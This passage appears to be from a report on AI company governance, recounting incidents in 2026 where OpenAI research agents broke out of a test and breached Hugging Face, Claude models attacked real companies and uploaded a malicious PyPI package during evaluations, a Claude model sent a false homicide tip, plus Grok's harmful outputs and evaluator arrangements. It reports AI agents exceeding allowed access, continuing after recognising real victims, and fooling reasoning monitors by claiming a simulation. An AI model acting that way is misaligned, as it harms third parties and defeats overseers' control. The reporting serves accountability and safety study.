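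On 17 July, while the ExploitGym test was still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led staff to discover that agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and they began stopping the test that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and OpenAI's staff realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

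OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate for the 19 July alarm about OpenAI's own systems but misleading about the intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected and ended six days before the alarm. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion only after Hugging Face had gone public.

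The disclosure came only one day after OpenAI made the connection, but OpenAI may have had little choice. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and the police already had a report, so outsiders would probably have identified OpenAI soon.

The first announcement also left out the messages in May, the alarm in June and the restart in July. These events came out later, and the technical report describes them in detail, including the on-call staff's advice. Few companies would volunteer that much about their own mistakes, although by then two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, were examining the agents' behaviour and planned to publish their findings.

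### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and they stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

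All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database of live records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and carried on.
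- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

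Anthropic began notifying Irregular and the three companies on Monday 27 July, but it had not reached one of the companies when it published. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's review, so Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's.

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the faulty test set-up than on the model's own conduct, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It also said its case differed from OpenAI's in that it had found the incidents through its own review, and its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had broken out of a closed one.

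Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of its defence of the models. It now thought the models had been too ready to conclude that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The July report had also not mentioned that Opus 4.7 deleted some of its victim's records.

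Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Its staff reran the model from points partway through the PyPI incident and added evidence that the environment was real. The model's output more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that a simulation may be a poor guide to how these models would behave on real systems.

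The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed it. Anthropic's staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. They found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs and had affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice. The faulty set-up at Irregular therefore can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct.

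### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious behaviour. It covers four kinds of action: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that a site had restricted, and evading limits on Claude's browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world effect to be minimal.

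The best-known case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, falsely saying that it might have information about a killing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded Anthropic that such cases involve grieving families.

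Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October about the false homicide tip its AI had sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays an Engadget report that the tip does not seem to have taken up any of detectives' time. That was partly luck, because a more convincing message could have sent detectives to question somebody.

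Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved. The company said some had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The police department identified itself in a public statement the same day.

The date of the tip is awkward for Anthropic because the company began its July review five days after Claude submitted it. That review covered only hacking tests, and this was an ordinary exercise in using websites. The September search covered many other kinds of test but found no similar case, probably because Anthropic was looking for break-ins. In October, Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This blunt measure will make some tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on anyone guessing what a model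 will do.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic filed its prospectus 17 days after the report. A company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to reveal known problems first, which may have affected the report's timing, but Anthropic had promised in September to publish more about its models' behaviour.

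### The two companies on one scale

Anthropic has published only the month of its earliest incidents, so the table gives a range of days for them.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: incidents disclosed in July | Anthropic: January incident | Anthropic: Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11–13 July | From April | January | 18 July |
| From the event to the company's discovery | 9 days | 85–114 days for the earliest | 182–242 days | More than 60 days |
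| From discovery to telling those affected | Same day | 3 days; one company not yet reached by 30 July | Unclear; by 9 September | Under three weeks |
| From discovery to public disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | 9–39 days | Under three weeks |
| Who found it | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection a week later | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Anthropic |
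| Harm | Code run on 41 machines; credentials and four code repositories taken | Three companies breached; malicious code run on 15 systems | Outside systems breached | One false tip, marked as spam |
| Main changes | Tighter network limits, wider monitoring, new rules for stopping tests | Live blocking of escape attempts, stricter terms for test suppliers | A much wider search of transcripts | No live web access in internal evaluations |
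| Part played by a mission body | Safety and Security Committee briefed and overseeing the review | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI appears far quicker than Anthropic on the table's measure of discovery, but that depends on the starting date. OpenAI took 55 days to work out that its agents were attacking outsiders if we count from around 26 May, when an internal team saw agents on the internet without permission, and 23 days if we count from the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI misread the warnings it had, while Anthropic is not known to have had any, because the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had examined closely enough.

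It is hard to say which failure is worse. A company that carries on after seeing a warning bears more responsibility for what follows, but a company that doesn't look will keep missing problems. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and might have stayed unnoticed if a competitor had not been publicly embarrassed.

OpenAI's incident did more damage, and its agents worked together and had to get past stronger barriers. Each of Anthropic's break-ins involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. But Anthropic's incidents reached more unrelated organisations and involved four different models over several months, which suggests a persistent weakness in how the company ran its tests.

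Both companies' first accounts were incomplete. OpenAI omitted the warnings, and Anthropic missed an incident and described its models too favorably. Anthropic attributes its mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. That trade seems reasonable, since victims need to know about stolen credentials at once but can wait for an analysis of the model's reasoning. However, it means a company's first statement deserves less trust than its later ones.

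### What the companies changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test altogether, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet. Its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on employees' coding tools, now also covers training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.

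OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved these monitors after studying the incident, so they are better suited to detecting it than to detecting a future incident that may look different.

Anthropic tested its own monitors in a similar way, with worse results. One set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation. A separate system does better by blocking suspicious actions as they happen. It ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August.

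Each company also argues that its customers face less risk than these events suggest, because its product safeguards would have caught much of the behaviour. Anthropic found that one product's safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and tools. The claim is plausible, though it rests on the companies' own tests. But product safeguards do little to protect a business like Hugging Face, which the agents attacked from a setting where none of those safeguards applied.

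### Where the boards and the trust were

OpenAI says it regularly briefs the Safety and Security Committee, which is overseeing the review of the incident, on the company's new controls. There is no public evidence that the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

The committee probably heard very little about them. If the leaders of incident response did not grasp what the agents were doing, part-time members of a nonprofit's board are unlikely to have known more. The mission-only rule didn't help either, because it binds directors, and nothing suggests that they decided to let the test run on 27 June or to restart testing on 7 July. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have been weighing profit against safety on either date. Its staff misjudged a danger, which a rule about motives can't prevent.

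OpenAI is now writing criteria for when staff must escalate this kind of behaviour and who can stop it. Its published description covers internal teams but includes no point at which they must inform the committee. Adding one would be easy and would let the committee use its authority before an incident instead of reviewing it afterwards.

Neither Anthropic's July disclosure nor the press coverage of the false tip describes any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees may have heard about the incidents privately, and their appointees sit on the board's safety and risk committee. But one of the trust's board seats was vacant throughout the period when Anthropic found and disclosed the incidents.

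Engineers made the most important decisions, which were how to seal off a test, who read its logs and when to stop it. Benefit corporation law affects those decisions only if directors ask the right questions. Ordinary corporations face the same problem. *Not For Private Gain* notes that models from Meta, which is not a benefit corporation, also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

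## Harmful output from Grok and xAI's response

The failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot, happened in public, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that few people were watching. Grok has its own account on X and replies publicly to posts that mention it, so a bad answer reaches strangers as well as the person who asked.

The main episodes date from May 2025 to January 2026, after xAI gave up benefit corporation status in May 2024. They are therefore evidence about the conduct of an ordinary company under Elon Musk's control, not of a benefit corporation.

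### "White genocide" replies, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's pay. The phrase refers to a false claim that white South Africans face a campaign of extermination. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has repeated versions of it.

The replies continued for several hours. xAI said the next day that someone had altered Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the day of the replies. The change to these standing instructions, which a chatbot receives before it reads a user's message, directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, but did not name the person responsible.

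xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch Grok's answers. Publishing the prompts was a real gain for outsiders, though Anthropic had done the same for Claude since 2024. The promise about review deserved more scepticism. In February 2025 xAI had already blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company therefore knew that one person could rewrite the prompt, and three months later one person still could.

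No regulator in the US, the EU or the UK is known to have opened a case over the May replies, and it isn't obvious which law the replies would have broken.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted replies that praised Adolf Hitler. It also described itself as "MechaHitler" and drew attention to people's Jewish surnames (Woodruff, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*). xAI deleted posts and switched off Grok's written replies on X that afternoon.

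xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to the code that feeds the Grok account, which had been live for 16 hours. On its account, the update brought back old instructions that encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok therefore copied extremist views from users. xAI removed the code, rebuilt that part of the system and promised to publish the account's new prompt.

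The company added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is probably true of the trigger, but it is a weak defence of the model, because better-trained safeguards should have kept instructions to be blunt and match a user's tone from leading it to praise Hitler. The episode also exposed a limit of the May reforms. xAI was publishing Grok's prompts by then, but the instructions it blamed apparently reached the account through a separate code change, so readers of the published prompts had little warning.

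Officials in Europe reacted more than those in the US. Poland's digital minister said he would take the matter to the European Commission. French police later searched X's Paris office as part of an investigation that covered Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which relayed a Deutsche Welle report. In the United States, the posts did xAI little commercial harm. The company released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and its Pentagon contract became public within a week.

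### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 X built Grok's image editor into the social network. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention Grok, and ask for a version with the person undressed. Grok would post the result in the same thread.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made. It estimated that about 3 million sexualised images appeared on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that seemed to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

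The figure for children is an extrapolation, and it is possible to work out how many images it rests on:

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{23{,}000}{4{,}600{,}000} = 100$$

Because the estimate is based on a count of about 100, chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction, to between about 18,000 and 28,000. Judging age from pictures adds an error that is harder to measure. Neither error changes the overall finding much. On the central estimate, Grok produced an average of one sexualised image of an apparent child every 41 seconds for eleven days.

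xAI did not describe this as a malfunction. Its parent SpaceX still holds the position it took early on, that users broke the terms of service and worked hard to get round the safeguards. Some certainly did. But Grok's permissiveness was partly a product decision. The company advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and on 14 January 2026 Musk posted that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, though not of real ones. In a post quoted by Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*, he also wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero."

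A rule that treats real and imaginary people differently can be difficult to enforce when an image generator starts from a written description, but it is much easier to enforce when the user starts from a photograph on somebody else's account. xAI could have refused to undress people in uploaded photographs from the day it launched the feature, without knowing who they were.

Early in January, Grok told users that image generation was for paying subscribers only. The subscriber limit let the images continue and, Virginia later complained, let the company earn money from them. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reported the next day that xAI had limited image editing for all users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). Part of the change applied only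 "where it's illegal", according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

The flood therefore lasted about three weeks, but the problem continued. Reuters reporters tested Grok in February and still got sexualised images of people, even after telling it that the subjects did not consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. Virginia's investigators found the moderation inconsistent and say that Grok told users which words to avoid so as not to trigger it.

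### Investigations in Europe

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content. The case concerns images that xAI's tool generated and X displayed. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

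Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, said the regulator would now concentrate on X's duties over illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about protecting children from pornography after X fixed an age-check fault that had little to do with Grok.

The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), a legal scholar, found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low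 risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The duty to assess risks has little effect if platforms can choose which of their products to assess.

The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. It did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the fine was for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and restricting researchers' access to data.

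France has gone furthest by using criminal law. Police and Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April, and investigating judges took over the case on 7 May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. The inquiry covers alleged abuse of X's algorithms as well as the images.

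### Lawsuits in the United States

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and then sent the company a cease and desist letter. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* lists the offences at issue, which include helping to create sexual images of people under 18. Thirty-five attorneys general, counting those of the US territories and the District of Columbia, also wrote to the company. According to WisPolitics, they asked it to delete the existing images, act against the users who made them, and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their posts.

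Nevada's attorney general signed that letter. The signature would have carried no extra weight if xAI had still been a Nevada benefit corporation, because the attorney general has no role in enforcing the state's benefit corporation law.

Consumer protection law has proved more useful. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, relies on a city ordinance. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both say that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The company's own assurances, such as X's "zero tolerance" policy on child exploitation, are therefore central to the case against it.

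Oregon's evidence includes the number of reports that xAI and X sent to the national clearing house for child exploitation, which rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise fits the state's account, but it could also mean that the companies had started looking harder. A more damaging figure from Oregon is that investigators could initially act on fewer than one in ten of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed.

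| Authority or claimant | Legal basis | Latest known step | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December 2026 | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Open; narrowed on 14 October 2026 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | With investigating judges since May 2026 | Depends on any charges |
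| Virginia | Consumer Protection Act | Sued on 23 November 2026 | $2,500 for each wilful violation |
| Oregon | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Sued on 23 November 2026 | $25,000 for each wilful violation |
| Baltimore | City consumer protection ordinance | Sued in March 2026 | Civil penalties |
| Private plaintiffs | Various | More than a dozen suits | Damages |

None of these proceedings is known to have produced a penalty over Grok so far. The private suits include a proposed class action by women in California, which a federal judge refused to pause or move to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. SpaceX responds that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach a person's privacy. This seems inconsistent with its public statement that explicit images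 of real people without their consent have no place on Grok.

xAI has been quick to go to court itself. SpaceX is suing at least two people who it says used Grok to make child abuse material. xAI challenged a Minnesota law, in force since 1 August, that bans services for making such images and allows fines of $500,000 a time, and it failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). It has also sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems.

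SpaceX had warned investors in an October securities filing that Virginia might take legal action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

### xAI's safeguards and the people behind them

SpaceX renamed xAI's business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026. The following month, a spokesperson said that software checks every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. The spokesperson also said that the company suspends abusers, reports them to the police and adjusts the filters as people find ways round them. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters for requests and images, proper testing before release, and outside evaluation. Both accounts could be true, since the company is describing late 2026 and most of the harm came in the previous winter.

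xAI had very few people to do this work. Its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, who sets that beside an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. CNN reported in January 2026 that three safety staff, including the head of product safety, had announced they were leaving. The size of the team now is not public.

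xAI's published safety framework would not have helped, because it does not cover sexual images. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't cover them either, so the gap is not peculiar to xAI.

### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm from a finished product. The best known of these concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them.

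OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In October 2025 it published an estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. xAI has published nothing comparable about Grok. Many of those people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, so the figure is a better measure of OpenAI's responsibility than of the harm it has done.

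OpenAI was less forthcoming in court. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, filed in November 2025, about four weeks after it became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of the product and cited terms of service he had broken. SpaceX makes much the same argument about Grok's users. The argument is fairer when applied to an adult making illegal images than to a child in distress.

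Families have continued to file suits. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). Plaintiffs in these cases generally blame the chatbot's design, as in the suit described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet weighed the evidence in the October suits.

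Adam Raine died six months before OpenAI took its present corporate form, and the woman with epilepsy died after the change, in 2026. Two deaths can't show whether the new form made ChatGPT safer, particularly as OpenAI was changing the product throughout for other reasons, including the lawsuits.

OpenAI responded to Raine's death by making specific changes and being somewhat open about why its safeguards had failed. xAI did the same within days of Grok's antisemitic replies and its replies about South Africa. It admitted much less about the images, possibly because it was selling sexual content, whereas nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

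### Extortion with Claude

Claude could not have caused an episode like Grok's in January 2026, because Anthropic did not offer a tool for making or editing photographs. That product choice prevented this category of harm without filters. In the closest documented equivalent, a customer used Claude against strangers.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Claude helped break into networks, decide which files to take and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a filter to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

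Anthropic found this case itself and published it without outside pressure. But Anthropic is the only source for the account, and the company noticed only after the criminal had reached 17 victims. Researchers could count Grok's images within days because anyone could see them on X, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can count the extortion attempts it missed. Anthropic's better reputation on misuse therefore rests partly on its own reporting, although there is no sign of harm to users on anything like the scale of Grok's.

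### What xAI did while it held the status

Little is known about xAI's conduct between April 2023 and May 2024, and for much of that time it had no product. It launched Grok for paying X subscribers in November 2023, advertising it as rebellious and willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. xAI was therefore already seeking the provocative style that shaped Grok in 2025 while Nevada law required the company's director to consider society as a whole.

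In March 2024 xAI published the weights of its first model, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download and use. The release could be seen as a public benefit because it gave researchers free access to a large model, though critics could object that nobody can recall a model once it is public. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for keeping its technology closed, which gave him another reason to release the weights.

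In April 2024, a summary written by Grok appeared on X as a news headline claiming that Iran had struck Tel Aviv, more than a week before Iran actually attacked Israel. That spring, the security company Adversa AI tested seven chatbots and found that Grok's safeguards were the easiest to bypass. These were small failures, ordinary for a new product with few users, and other companies' chatbots also produced falsehoods and had safeguards that similar tricks could bypass.

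On 21 May 2024, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, xAI and 15 other AI companies signed voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework. At about the same time, xAI was removing the public purpose from its charter.

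## Outside evaluators and staff who dissent

Anyone with an X account could see what Grok was posting in January 2026, but the public can't watch a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic. To learn about one, it depends on outside evaluators whom the company lets in and employees willing to speak up. Benefit corporation law gives neither group any special rights.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would accept them whether or not its competitors did.

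The nonprofit METR supplied the first team, as Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can require redactions, which Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) describes as limited to sensitive information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, with less access and less freedom to publish than METR's team.

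METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and it applies to much of what matters in a study of how fast a company is progressing. METR was at least able to tell readers about the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

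METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

This is close to the doubling that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses as a threshold for automated research, so small differences in the estimate matter. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low but found it plausible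 that the true one was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's more confident assessment.

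Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies' employees, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges the social ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The lack of secure authority is the most serious problem, because Anthropic invited METR and could stop doing so, whereas a bank can't send away examiners appointed under the law. METR has some protection because ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, but only as long as Anthropic cares about the embarrassment.

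Cotra (2026) raised a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If that is right, an evaluator's verdict is partly a judgement call, and readers need the evidence behind it. The redactions at Anthropic removed much of that evidence.

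### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's contracts used to require outside testers to get written approval before publishing and to treat results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI disclosed these terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, matching Amodei's pledge.

Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help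 monitor and debug training.

All of this falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
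|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
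| Can the evaluator say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the unredacted report | Unclear | Unclear | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its public report can cover only released models.

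*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule helps keep gossip out of Apollo's reports, but it also weakens the main advantage of working on site, where people may mention what the documents leave out.

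Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers from a group called Nightingale said that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

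OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's known terms in one respect. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete findings. The committee's part-time members will therefore get some information about OpenAI's models from people who don't work for OpenAI's managers. It is unclear whether the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust see METR's unredacted work.

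Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but insisted that they did not keep Altman's promise. He was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thought its role looked like contract work. Outside testers have already been useful to OpenAI. In an exercise reported in October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models.

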